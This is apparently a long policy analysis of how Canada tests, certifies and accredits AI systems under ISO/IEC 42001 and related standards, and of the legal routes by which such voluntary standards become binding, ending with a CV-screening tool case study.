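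Unlike certification, an institute's evaluation also has no fixed pass mark, and the testers can change their approach when they find something odd. This flexibility is useful for research on new dangers, but it makes results hard to compare. The strategy lists the institute's evaluations and SCC's work on standards-based testing as separate actions and does not specify how one should contribute to the other. It would make sense for the institute to develop the methods and for SCC to take those that have stopped changing to the standards committees.

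### Standardise now, or wait?

Singapore proposed the generative AI part of the 42119 series, which the ISO/IEC committee on AI discussed at a meeting in April 2026. More than 250 experts were expected to attend, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reports that the main benefit Singapore sees is that different testers' results would be reproducible and comparable. The proposal builds on test tools that Singapore had already developed, which gives the committee a starting point.

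Another reason to hurry is that AI testing is already on the market. In January 2026, SGS was selling red teaming and chatbot tests and describing its AI testing as aligned with ISO/IEC 42119, though only the standard's overview had been published. Such tests may be good, but a buyer comparing two suppliers with reports from different laboratories can't easily tell whether the laboratories tested equally thoroughly.

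The argument for waiting to set a standard is strongest on bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article on Europe's standards bodies, reports critics' view that methods for detecting and reducing bias are so unsettled that people with opposing interests may be unable to agree on them. If a standards committee decides anyway, it makes the kind of choice that the AI Certification Working Group wants to leave to governments. Early standards can also preserve weak methods. Once laboratories have bought the tools and suppliers have tuned their products to the test, both have a reason to resist a better test.

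Most of the disagreement goes away if the committees separate the rules for running and reporting a test from the decision about what counts as passing. Laboratories already know enough to agree that a report should identify the exact version tested, explain who chose the cases and how, count repeated runs properly and include the uncertainty. Waiting for better science before requiring those things would mostly protect sloppy testers. Pass marks should come later, one use at a time, starting with narrow tasks such as transcribing hearings, where people can agree on what a mistake is. For cyberattacks and other severe risks, it is too early to fix either the questions or the pass mark, because a model that passes this year's test may face better attackers next year.

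## Accrediting the certifiers and getting certificates recognised abroad

The value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on the organisation that issued it, because buyers can't repeat the audit themselves. One certifier might send two experienced auditors to a company for a week, while another might skim the company's policies on a video call and issue a certificate the same afternoon.

### How SCC accredits a certifier

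SCC works under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. An audit firm that wanted to certify AI management systems would first apply to SCC, listing its offices, staff and the standards it wants to audit against. Before going further, SCC has to confirm that it has assessors who understand the subject, and people who know both AI and accreditation are probably hard to find.

The assessors read the firm's procedures, its rules for choosing auditors and its analysis of conflicts of interest. Then they visit the office, interview staff and go through client files. If a file showed that the firm spent six days on an audit when its own formula required nine, the assessors would ask why.

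SCC also watches the firm's auditors work with a real client, because paperwork doesn't show whether an auditor asks good questions. Accreditors call this witnessing. The firm must deal with any nonconformities, and people who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit it.

The decision covers a defined scope, which can be narrow. For example, Standards Council of Canada (2024) lists seven sectors in which the Canadian General Standards Board may certify environmental management systems. Two of them, recycling and public administration, carry the condition that SCC must still witness the board's work there.

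Accreditation then runs in four-year cycles, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *Programme d'accréditation des systèmes de management (PASM)* (2024). SCC does surveillance in each of the first three years and a full reassessment in the fourth. In each cycle it witnesses at least one initial or recertification audit for every standard the firm certifies against. If the Halifax firm did 25 such audits a year for one standard, SCC could witness as few as one in about 100. SCC can require more witnessed audits where it sees more risk. Auditors know when an assessor is in the room, so client files from unwitnessed audits may be better evidence of how they usually work.

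A client can refuse to let SCC watch, but unless SCC accepts the reason, such as a security clearance, the certifier must withdraw that client's accredited certificate or face sanctions. SCC can also suspend a certifier's accreditation, reduce its scope or withdraw it. Clients who did nothing wrong may then have to move to another certifier to keep an accredited certificate.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

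ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published on 7 July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Indian checklist from NABCB reproduces them clause by clause.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team must collectively understand the client's technical area, such as image recognition or fraud detection, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the relevant part of the management system. One year of AI experience is not much preparation for auditing a company that trains its own models, so the quality of the audit depends heavily on how well the certifier chooses the team.

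Audit team leaders are supposed to have trained under someone who has done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such people existed in 2025, so the standard lets three information security audits count instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Until then, a company can get an accredited certificate from a team whose leader learned the job entirely on information security audits.

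The standard also has a method for working out how long an audit should take. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from an audit firm, gives the number of auditor days by "AI headcount" and role:

| AI headcount | AI developer, provider or user | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

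Audit time rises more slowly than headcount. A developer with 175 people gets less than three times as many days as one with 10. This is partly reasonable, because a large company's AI policy doesn't take 17 times as long to read. But the table doesn't take into account the number of AI systems. A developer with 15 people and 40 systems would start from four days, including time to write the audit report. If documents, management interviews and the report took half of that, the auditor could spend less than three hours on each of six sampled systems. Sensiba mentions organisational complexity as another factor, so a careful certifier should add days for a company like this.

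To stay impartial, a certifier may not advise its clients or do internal audits for them, even if it calls the audits assessments. It also may not outsource certification audits to another organisation. Clients must say before the audit whether they will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data, and if the certifier can't audit properly without it, the audit cannot go ahead. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise call its most revealing records trade secrets and still get a certificate.

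### MHM Advisory and the draft standard

SCC's first accredited AI certifier was MHM Advisory, a Calgary firm founded in 2020 that mainly audits cyber security. Elias Rafoul, SCC's vice-president for accreditation, told Sartoretto that SCC chose to accredit MHM while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. The pilot had given SCC enough evidence to decide what competence to expect and what to look for when witnessing audits.

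The accreditation and the final standard are closer in date than that account suggests. The Standards Council of Canada's *Portée d'accréditation* (2025), which sets out MHM's scope, dates the latest accreditation to 16 July 2025, nine days after the final standard came out. It still lists the 2023 draft as the criterion, so SCC presumably did the assessment before the final text was available.

MHM's accreditation for AI was also conditional, pending verification by SCC. SCC doesn't explain in the scope document what it still had to verify. One difficulty with new programmes is that SCC can't witness an AI audit until the certifier has a client, and clients may prefer a certifier that is already accredited. Such conditions can last a long time. Standards Council of Canada (2024) attached a similar note to MHM's privacy programme in the June 2024 version of the scope, and the note was still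 there 13 months later.

After the final text was published, SCC started moving MHM to it and said it would assess all later applicants against that edition. In a transition like this, a certifier normally compares its procedures with the new text, changes what no longer fits and shows the accreditor the result. For MHM, that probably meant checking its auditors' qualifications, how it calculates audit time and the wording of its certificates.

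SCC had good reasons not to wait. ISO/IEC 42001 had been out since December 2023, and companies could already buy unaccredited certificates. The American accreditation body ANAB had opened its programme in January 2024 and received 15 applications, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. The Singapore Accreditation Council started its own on 17 February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. If SCC had waited, Canadian certifiers would have had to go abroad for accreditation or do without. The main rules on impartiality and audit procedure were also already final, in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

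The main argument for waiting is that the missing part was what a buyer of an AI certificate would care about, including how much auditors must know about AI and how long they must spend on an audit. Requirements can change between a draft and the final text, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate which version the certifier had to meet. SCC also used the 2023 draft, although the final draft had gone to a vote between February and April 2025, according to ISO. Starting early still seems the better choice, mainly because the decision was easy to correct. But the benefit was smaller than SCC's account implies, because the accreditation came after the final text.

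At least one other certifier, PwC's Canadian firm, now has SCC accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to PwC's *Certification and Verification Services*, which also lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the rules the firm works under. Canadian companies can also use foreign certifiers. The Norwegian certifier DNV, for instance, has certified the staffing firm Tundra Technical Solutions, its first ISO/IEC 42001 client in Canada.

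The impartiality of both SCC-accredited certifiers is open to question. PwC's page *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* also offers internal audits and hands-on help with building an AI management system, though only to organisations PwC does not certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter, barring a certification body and every other part of the same legal entity from offering management system consultancy to anyone. PwC may keep the two businesses in separate legal entities, but the page doesn't say, so a prospective client should ask whether it does.

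IS Partners' *Axiom GRC accelerates North American expansion* (2026) announced in June that Axiom GRC, a group that sells both compliance advice and audits, had bought MHM. If another company in the group has advised a client, the usual safeguard is for MHM to wait two years before certifying that client's management system. The announcement promises "integrated compliance, assurance, and advisory solutions" and describes MHM as providing ISO advisory services. This may just be loose marketing, since certifiers are allowed to check whether a client is ready for an audit. But they are not allowed to market their audits as linked with consultancy, so SCC should look at how the group sells the two.

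### Why SCC wants sector schemes

Better auditors can help only to a limited extent because ISO/IEC 42001 is so general, so SCC wants sector-specific schemes for higher-risk uses. Sartoretto gives food safety and forestry as models.

In forestry, chain-of-custody certification tracks wood from the forest to the shop. A sawmill has to record how much certified wood it buys and how much it sells as certified. If it bought enough certified wood to make 1,000 cubic metres of boards but sold 1,500 as certified, the auditor can identify a problem without debating what "sustainable" means.

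A scheme for hiring software could use a similar check. The auditor would compare the supplier's release log with its signed bias tests. If there were 14 releases and only 11 tests, three versions would have gone out untested. Two auditors would reach the same answer, and an SCC assessor watching them could easily tell if they skipped the check.

A sector scheme can also require more of the accreditor. Under one version of the aerospace rules, SCC must witness every kind of audit in the certification cycle at least once, including surveillance, whereas the general minimum is one audit per standard. But each scheme needs its own criteria and trained people, and Canada may not have enough AI companies in a given sector to pay for them. Starting with one or two areas, such as hiring and health care, would be sensible.

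### How a Canadian certificate counts abroad

A hospital in Singapore that is considering software from Winnipeg has no reason to know how good SCC is. Accreditation bodies help solve this problem by evaluating one another. A team from other countries evaluates SCC, partly by watching its assessors at work. If the evaluation goes well, SCC can sign a multilateral recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

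Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran an arrangement covering certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran a separate one covering laboratories. Their merged successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began full operations on 1 January 2026 with a single arrangement, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Existing accreditations still count, and the old marks, including IAF's, remain valid during the changeover. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, says the first members include 156 accreditation bodies.

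IAAC, the group for the Americas, says in *International recognition* that regional groups still support the peer evaluations and are themselves evaluated every four years.

SCC's accreditation is recognised internationally one field at a time. IAAC's *SCC* reports that IAAC accepted SCC's accreditation of information security certifiers in January 2022. SCC's 2024 overview of its programmes lists most of them as internationally recognised, but not privacy, and it predates the AI programme. The Standards Council of Canada's *Management Systems* also claims recognition for "most" of its programmes. A foreign buyer should therefore ask SCC whether its AI programme is now recognised before relying on a Canadian AI certificate. Without that recognition, the accreditation would still be genuine, but accreditation bodies elsewhere would not have agreed to treat it as equal to theirs.

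The Global Accreditation Cooperation arrangement is between accreditation bodies and does not oblige customers or governments to accept anything. The British accreditor's description of the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", in UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, is therefore too strong. The Standards Council of Canada warns in its corporate plan that German law recognises only accreditations from Germany's own national body. If other countries do the same, certifiers may have to pay for several accreditations and pass the cost on. BSI already holds two for ISO/IEC 42001, one British and one Dutch, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*.

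### Could a Canadian body assess AI for the EU market?

EU law requires a notified body to assess some high-risk AI systems. EU states normally give this role to organisations established in the EU. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may also do this work if it meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

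Canada's trade deal with the EU, known as CETA, has applied provisionally since 2017 and includes a protocol under which each side can accept the other's conformity assessments. The Standards Council of Canada says this saves exporters time and money. But the protocol, as signed, covers only listed categories of goods, including electrical equipment, toys, machinery and recreational craft. AI systems are not among them, nor are they on a second list of categories that the two sides agreed to consider adding, which includes medical devices.

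The fact that CETA is "an agreement" is a weak argument for authorising Canadian bodies under Article 39, because under the article such bodies "may" be authorised, and the protocol provides a way to authorise them only for the goods it covers. Machines that contain AI are a harder case, because a Canadian body that the EU already accepts for machinery has part of what it needs but would still have to show that it can assess the AI against the AI Act.

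So a Canadian body cannot currently act as a notified body for AI systems in general. The EU and Canada would first have to extend the protocol to AI or sign a separate agreement. Canada would then have to designate bodies that can assess AI systems. SCC's current AI programme would not be enough, because it accredits certifiers to audit organisations rather than AI systems. The Act's preamble encourages the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries, and Canada could cite this in negotiations.

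Until then, a Canadian certifier could set up a company in an EU country and apply for designation there. It could also do testing as a subcontractor for an existing notified body, which would remain responsible for the result. BSI's Dutch accreditation suggests how a certifier based outside the EU can establish itself there, and ITWeb reports that BSI is also being evaluated as a notified body for the AI Act. A small Canadian firm would probably find subcontracting more realistic.

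### How to check a certificate

A buyer such as the bank considering the Winnipeg company's hiring software can do most of the checks in a few minutes. The first is to see who issued the certificate. KPMG, for example, names Schellman Compliance as the certifier of its Canadian firm and describes it as accredited, so a reader knows which company to look up.

Next, the buyer should look for an accreditation mark and check that the accreditation body behind it has signed the international arrangement for this kind of certificate. Some certifiers display the mark of an accreditation body that sounds impressive but that nobody has evaluated. Jose Costa of MHM also warns about cheap unaccredited offers. His firm competes with those offers, but the warning is reasonable because the buyer has no easy way to tell whether an unaccredited auditor does good work.

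The certifier's accreditation must also cover ISO/IEC 42001. SCC first accredited MHM in November 2023, but the firm's scope in June 2024 did not include AI. Any AI certificate MHM issued that summer would have been unaccredited, even though the firm could truthfully have called itself SCC-accredited. SCC publishes a directory of accredited certifiers and their scopes, and a buyer should check the AI entry for conditions.

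The certificate's scope can also mislead buyers. If the Winnipeg company had certified only the assistant that summarises its staff meetings, it could still put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website, but the bank would learn nothing about the hiring software. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers must forbid clients from implying that a certificate covers a product or anything else outside its scope. A buyer who sees "our hiring tool is ISO 42001 certified" can complain to the certifier, which has to act on misleading claims.

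The buyer should also check the dates, but a certificate that expires in 2028 may already be suspended, and a PDF won't show that. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid and what it covers, so an email is often the best check. The buyer can also search the international database of accredited certificates. SCC's criteria for MHM include the rules for uploading certificates to this database, so if one of MHM's accredited certificates is missing, the buyer should ask why.

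## How a voluntary standard becomes binding in Canada

Canadian law doesn't require companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001, but it does require hockey helmets to meet a standard that a committee wrote by much the same procedure. Governments, large customers and courts can give a standard force in several ways, some of which already affect AI.

### Writing a standard into a regulation

A voluntary standard can become binding in Canada through incorporation by reference, in which a regulation requires compliance with a standard without reproducing its text. The standard is then as binding as if the regulator had copied it word for word. For example, one sentence in the Government of Canada's *Ice Hockey Helmet Regulations* (2016) requires hockey helmets to meet standard Z262.1 from the Canadian Standards Association (now CSA Group), "as amended from time to time". A company that sells a helmet that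 does not meet the standard breaks the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act and risks a recall or a fine. The Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018) report more than 5,000 references to standards in federal, provincial and territorial regulations.

Since a 2015 amendment, the federal *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985) has given anyone who can make a federal regulation a general power to incorporate a document in it, either as the document stood on a particular date or as its publisher amends it. The power to make the regulation itself has to come from another statute. The product safety act provides that power for helmets, but no federal act provides it for AI systems in general, which is the main obstacle to making AI standards binding this way.

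A fixed reference includes the date of the standard. In one of the guidelines' examples, underground fuel tanks must follow CAN/ULC-S603-14, the 2014 edition, and a later edition has no legal effect until the regulator amends the regulation. A moving reference applies to the latest edition. The federal *Ice Hockey Helmet Regulations* (2011) included the words "as amended", so when CSA replaced its 2009 edition in 2015, the legal duty changed without a new regulation.

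The Standards Council of Canada recommends moving references for fast-changing technology, which seems right for AI, but a law that uses one stays current only if the committee keeps the standard current. CSA's *Ice hockey helmets* (2026) lists earlier editions from 1973, 1975, 1983, 1990 and 2009, so helmet makers had no new edition for the 19 years between 1990 and 2009.

SCC also recommends a fixed reference whenever a regulation cites particular clauses, because a new edition may renumber them. An AI regulator might well want only parts of ISO/IEC 42001, such as the impact assessment and the data controls, and would then have to give up automatic updates. Some provinces recognise a compromise that treats an amendment to the current edition differently from a new edition, but federal policy does not.

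CAN-ASC-6.2, the standard on accessible AI, is probably the best candidate for this route, since the Accessible Canada Act already allows the federal government to make accessibility regulations. A regulator can normally incorporate the government's own documents only as they stand on a fixed date. The Statutory Instruments Act makes an exception for standards writers that SCC has accredited, so the regulations could apparently incorporate the standard as amended over time, even though Accessibility Standards Canada, which wrote it, is a federal body. The regulations would bind federal departments and federally regulated companies such as banks and airlines, but not grocery chains.

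### Requiring a certificate

The helmet regulation doesn't mention a certificate, but provinces are stricter about electrical products. In Ontario, a regulation under the Electricity Act, 1998 prohibits the sale of an electrical product without approval. A toaster normally shows this approval with the mark of a certification body accredited by SCC. An accredited inspection body can evaluate a one-off machine on site. A certifier that loses its accreditation can no longer approve products for the Ontario market.

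A province could ban unapproved hiring software in the same way, but the ban would work badly today. Hiring software has no agreed pass mark, and SCC's AI programme accredits certifiers to audit organisations, not software. Toasters, by contrast, have detailed product standards with pass marks, laboratories that have run the tests for decades, and inspectors who can take an uncertified toaster off the shelf.

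Federal law already requires some makers of medical devices to have a management system certificate. Health Canada sorts devices into four classes by risk. To get a licence for a device in Class II, III or IV, the manufacturer needs a certificate to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulations incorporate that standard by reference. Since 2019, the certificate has had to come through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use the program's audits.

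This route affects AI. If Health Canada puts software that sorts emergency patients by urgency in Class II or higher, a company can't legally sell it without the certificate. For the two highest classes, the manufacturer must also submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. A regulator that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for high-risk AI would be wise to ask for evidence about the product itself too.

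### Contracts, supervisors and courts

A customer can make a standard binding by putting it in a contract, and the federal government is a very large customer. In March 2025 it launched the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification for defence suppliers, which it is introducing in phases. At the lowest level, a supplier assesses itself every year. At the middle level, an accredited certification body assesses the supplier, and at the highest level the Department of National Defence does. A supplier that doesn't comply pays no fine, but it can't win a contract that requires the certificate, which may be worse than a fine for a company that sells mostly to the military.

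Federal departments have had rules for their own AI since 2019, when the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete and publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment that ATB used in SCC's pilot. The department must also test the data for bias, tell people about the automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. Higher-impact systems also need outside review and a person to make the final decision.

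The directive binds departments, not their suppliers, but a department can't test software if the supplier refuses access, so it needs a contract that gives it access. In *Canada's new AI for All strategy*, the law firm BLG expects purchasing criteria to include more requirements of this kind, and thinks the promised federal AI certificate could in practice become a condition that suppliers must meet to bid.

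The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises financial institutions, and its Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027. If a bank ignores the guideline, OSFI can raise its assessment of the bank's risk, watch the bank more closely and, where a practice is unsafe or unsound, order the bank to change it. OSFI can do this even though the guideline isn't a statute and breaking it isn't an offence.

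Under E-23, an institution must keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each and apply stricter checks to riskier ones. It must also monitor models in use and decide when to retire them. The guideline covers AI models but lets institutions choose their own methods, so they could use ISO/IEC 42001 to help organise the work. A supplier's certificate could provide some of the information an institution needs, but the institution would still have to check that the model works on its own customers.

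Courts can also give a voluntary standard some force after something has gone wrong. A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant did not take reasonable care, and a judge can use industry standards to decide what reasonable care was. Compliance helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist's tyre got caught in the gap beside a railway track on a city street. The Supreme Court of Canada held the railway liable even though federal rules allowed a gap that wide.

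In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Regular testing against a recognised standard would have given the airline a better argument, though it might still have lost. Litigation is a slow and uneven way to make a standard binding, because the standard matters only when someone is harmed, realises it and can afford to bring a claim.

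### The AI law that died

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have given the federal government the general power over AI that it lacks. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, which the original text left for later regulations to define. In November 2023 the minister proposed listing seven kinds of high-impact system in the act itself, including those used in hiring.

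A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to identify risks of harm and biased output, reduce them, and monitor whether its measures worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to. The minister could have ordered an audit and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered the company to stop using the system. Breaking the main duties could have brought a fine of $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever was higher, and the worst offences would have carried higher fines and prison.

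The bill required "measures" against risk but didn't define which measures would be adequate, and standards were one way to do that. In a March 2023 companion paper, ISED said it planned to consult on which standards and certifications could help show that AI systems met Canadians' expectations. It allowed about two years from the bill's passage to the first regulations.

AIDA died with the rest of Bill C-27 in January 2025. Even if Parliament had passed it that month, the first detailed rules would have arrived in about 2027 on ISED's timetable. The loss still matters because AIDA would have created a duty that regulators could attach standards to once those standards were good enough.

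In June 2026 the government chose not to revive it. "AI for All" relies instead on changes to particular laws, public spending and existing rules on privacy, human rights and consumer protection. BLG argues that this may make compliance harder, since companies have to reconcile several sets of obligations, and a small company will probably miss something.

### The transparency consultation and Bill C-36

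The government's consultation on AI transparency, which closed in September 2026, could lead to new duties. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) asked about labelling, incidents, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, giving them consistent information about what systems can do, and tracking AI agents. ISED promised a "What We Heard" report on the responses but does not seem to have published it yet.

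In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues for a statute. It would require companies to publish their AI safety policies and how they escalate dangerous cases, be open about the works in their training data, and report each year on government demands for user data. The Canadian Bar Association is more cautious in *Advancing AI transparency*, preferring rules in proportion to risk over a label on every use of AI.

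A transparency law would be a good place to use standards. A duty to report "serious incidents" means little if one company counts every wrong answer and another counts only injuries. A standard could define the terms and the reporting format, so Parliament could keep the duty short and leave the details to a standards committee.

The privacy reform, Bill C-36, is the closest thing to a new legal route for certification. It would replace the private-sector part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36* (2026) dates PIPEDA to 2000 and reports that it has never been substantively updated for AI. The government's two earlier reform bills, in 2020 and 2022, did not pass, according to *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*.

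The Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes a privacy division, inside a new federal commission, that would approve codes of practice and certification programmes. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law*, a code would have to give people roughly as much protection as the act, or more. The criteria for certification will come in later regulations, according to the law firm Fasken (2026), so it is not yet clear whether an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would count towards approval.

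Certification could help companies that send personal data abroad. They would first have to assess the privacy risks and take steps to reduce them, and Bennett Jones' *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* lists approved codes and certifications among the accepted steps. This could create demand for certification, because many AI suppliers run their models on servers outside Canada.

The bill also allows penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torkin Manes. Under Bill C-27, the Privacy Commissioner could not have recommended a penalty against a company for breaking a duty if the company was complying with an approved certification programme that covered that duty. If C-36 ends up with a similar rule, the quality of the audits will matter a lot, because companies could buy protection from fines by hiring a lax certifier.

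C-36 covers personal information, though, not AI in general, so it would largely not apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to an anonymous user. It would require organisations to disclose automated decisions that could significantly affect someone, but it does not bring back AIDA, as AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* notes.

Bill C-36 had its first reading on 15 June, and no second-reading activity had been recorded by late August (Parliament of Canada, 2026). On 19 September it was still waiting for the fall session, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). Geist doubts that the bill will make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.

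### A CV-screening tool from Montréal

Suppose a Montréal company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks candidates. The company needs no licence, and no Canadian regulator has to approve the tool before sale. Most of the legal duties fall on the employers who use the tool, and they will pass many of these duties back to the company by contract. The duties depend on who the employer is.

| Customer | Main rules | Where a standard would help |
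|---|---|---|
| Retailer in Québec | Privacy impact assessment; notice and reasons for fully automated decisions; Québec's human rights charter | Records that can explain a ranking |
| Ontario manufacturer with 80 employees | Notice of AI screening in public job postings; Ontario Human Rights Code | A bias test that a non-expert can rely on |
| Bank | PIPEDA; Canadian Human Rights Act; Guideline E-23 from May 2027 | Test reports and a model inventory |
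| Federal department | Directive on Automated Decision-Making; a check of assessment methods for bias under the Public Service Employment Act | Evidence for the Algorithmic Impact Assessment |

Québec has the most detailed privacy rules. Before buying the tool, the retailer must assess its effects on privacy. If the tool rejects candidates without a person's involvement, the retailer must tell them about the automated decision, explain it on request, and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. These duties have applied since September 2023, and fines can reach $25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

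The duty to notify applies only to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, a tool ranks their CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 20. The recruiter chooses among those 20, but the tool's ranking alone seems to have eliminated the other 280. The supplier may say the decision isn't exclusively automated because a person is involved, and a regulator could reasonably disagree. A standard could help by defining what a human review has to include, such as reading a random sample of the low-ranked CVs.

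Ontario's newer rule requires much less. Since January 2026, employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. An employer can comply with one sentence and doesn't have to test how well the tool works.

Human rights law applies everywhere in Canada and is probably the biggest legal risk for all four customers. BLG notes that an employer can break it without meaning to discriminate, so blaming the software is a poor defence. In the leading case, British Columbia required forest firefighters to run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. Tawney Meiorin, who already did the job well, took about 49 seconds too long and was dismissed. University researchers had designed the fitness test, but only about 35 per cent of women passed on their first attempts, compared with 65 to 70 per cent of men. In 1999 the Supreme Court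 found the requirement discriminatory because the government had not shown that a firefighter needed to meet it to work safely.

A CV-screening tool could be challenged in the same way. If it ranks older applicants lower, the employer needs to show that what it measures is necessary for the job. ISO/IEC 42001 certification would not show that, just as the researchers' expertise was not enough to justify the running test.

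Testing would help more, but a small employer can't do much of it alone. Suppose 60 younger and 40 older people apply to the Ontario manufacturer, and the tool shortlists 15 of the younger ones (25 per cent) and 6 of the older ones (15 per cent). Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. With 600 younger and 400 older applicants and the same percentages, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

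The supplier can pool results from many employers and see a pattern that no single employer could see. A standard could require the supplier to do this, set the minimum sample and fix the format of the report. A standard would add most to existing law here, because human rights statutes forbid the discriminatory result but don't specify how a supplier should look for it. Pooling would need care under privacy law because it involves applicants' ages and other sensitive facts.

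The standards for this job are only partly ready. ISO/IEC 42001 could organise the supplier's records, and the specification on bias could guide its tests. CAN-ASC-6.2 would help the supplier find features that disadvantage people with disabilities. None of the three would give the manufacturer a limit on how large a gap is acceptable.

### Is a standard without a statute worth much?

Critics say that voluntary standards create no duty and carry no penalty, so the careless companies that most need them can ignore them. BetaKit's *Have thoughts on AI transparency?* (2026) reports that some critics found the national strategy too weak on privacy and AI safety. The examples mostly support the critics' view of voluntary standards. The standards for helmets, toasters and medical devices are all backed by a statute and someone to enforce it. Procurement can make a standard binding without a new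 statute, but only for companies that want the government's business, and negligence claims come only after the harm.

The critics' argument is weaker where a statute already covers the harm. The Québec retailer must explain automated decisions or face large fines, and every employer in Canada must avoid discrimination. These laws give little detail on how to comply, and a standard can supply some. The legal gap is widest for general-purpose AI models. A company can release one in Canada without any safety test, unless it sells the model for a regulated use such as medical diagnosis.

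Supporters of the government's approach reply that standards are faster to produce than statutes, suit international trade and can become binding one sector at a time. The record of privacy legislation supports their point about speed, since none of the three bills introduced over six years had become law by September 2026. A standards committee can work faster than Parliament, but nobody requires it to, and 19 years passed between two editions of the helmet standard.

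Medical devices are good evidence for the trade argument, since a manufacturer can use one audit in five countries. This required the five regulators to agree to use the same audits, in addition to a shared standard. No comparable arrangement among regulators exists for AI management systems.

The argument for a sector-by-sector approach is strong for banks and medical devices, where a regulator already has expertise and powers. It is weaker for hiring, because federal and provincial labour, privacy and human rights bodies each cover part of it and none of them approves software. Under a sector approach, a tool that screens tenants or job applicants could have several partial overseers, none of which checks whether it works.

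On balance, the critics are right that high-risk AI needs a statutory duty. The technical detail should sit outside the statute, as supporters argue, so that it is easier to change. Canada could do both with a short act rather than all of AIDA. The act could name a regulator, set penalties, require companies to test and monitor AI used for decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, and let regulations incorporate standards as they mature. Until good standards exist, the regulator could enforce the general duty case by case, which would be less predictable for companies but better than waiting.

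### When a committee writes the law

One objection to incorporation by reference is that it lets members of a standards committee, many of them employees of the companies affected, write rules that bind everyone the regulation covers. With a moving reference, which automatically adopts later versions of the standard, they can also change those rules without a vote in Parliament or a minister's signature.

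A witness before a House of Commons committee defended the practice, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, by describing standards-writing as a consultative process in which "every stakeholder has a say". That describes the aim fairly, but it describes who takes part less accurately, especially on the mirror committees, which have no strict rule requiring balanced membership. The job applicants whom a hiring standard is supposed to protect are unlikely to sit on any of these committees.

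Legal safeguards apply mainly when a regulation first incorporates a standard. Parliament decides who may make the regulation, the regulator decides which standard to name, and a parliamentary committee can review the regulation and propose to revoke it. Under Canada's Statutory Instruments Act, the incorporated document does not have to appear in the *Canada Gazette*, the official publication for new regulations, so a new edition can take effect with much less notice than an amended regulation would get.

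The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) uses moving references, but warns that it may have no input into a new edition, which may serve Canadians less well than the old one. Its staff therefore often join the committees that write the documents it relies on. It also considers whether companies need time to adapt to a new edition. An AI regulator should do the same, though it would need technical staff whom companies also want to hire.

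The public seems uneasy about this kind of delegation. In 2022 the federal government consulted on letting all regulators use moving references to their own internal documents. CNSC reports that most organisations supported the idea and most individuals opposed it, with worries about oversight and accountability. Those were government documents, so people might well worry more about documents written by a private committee.

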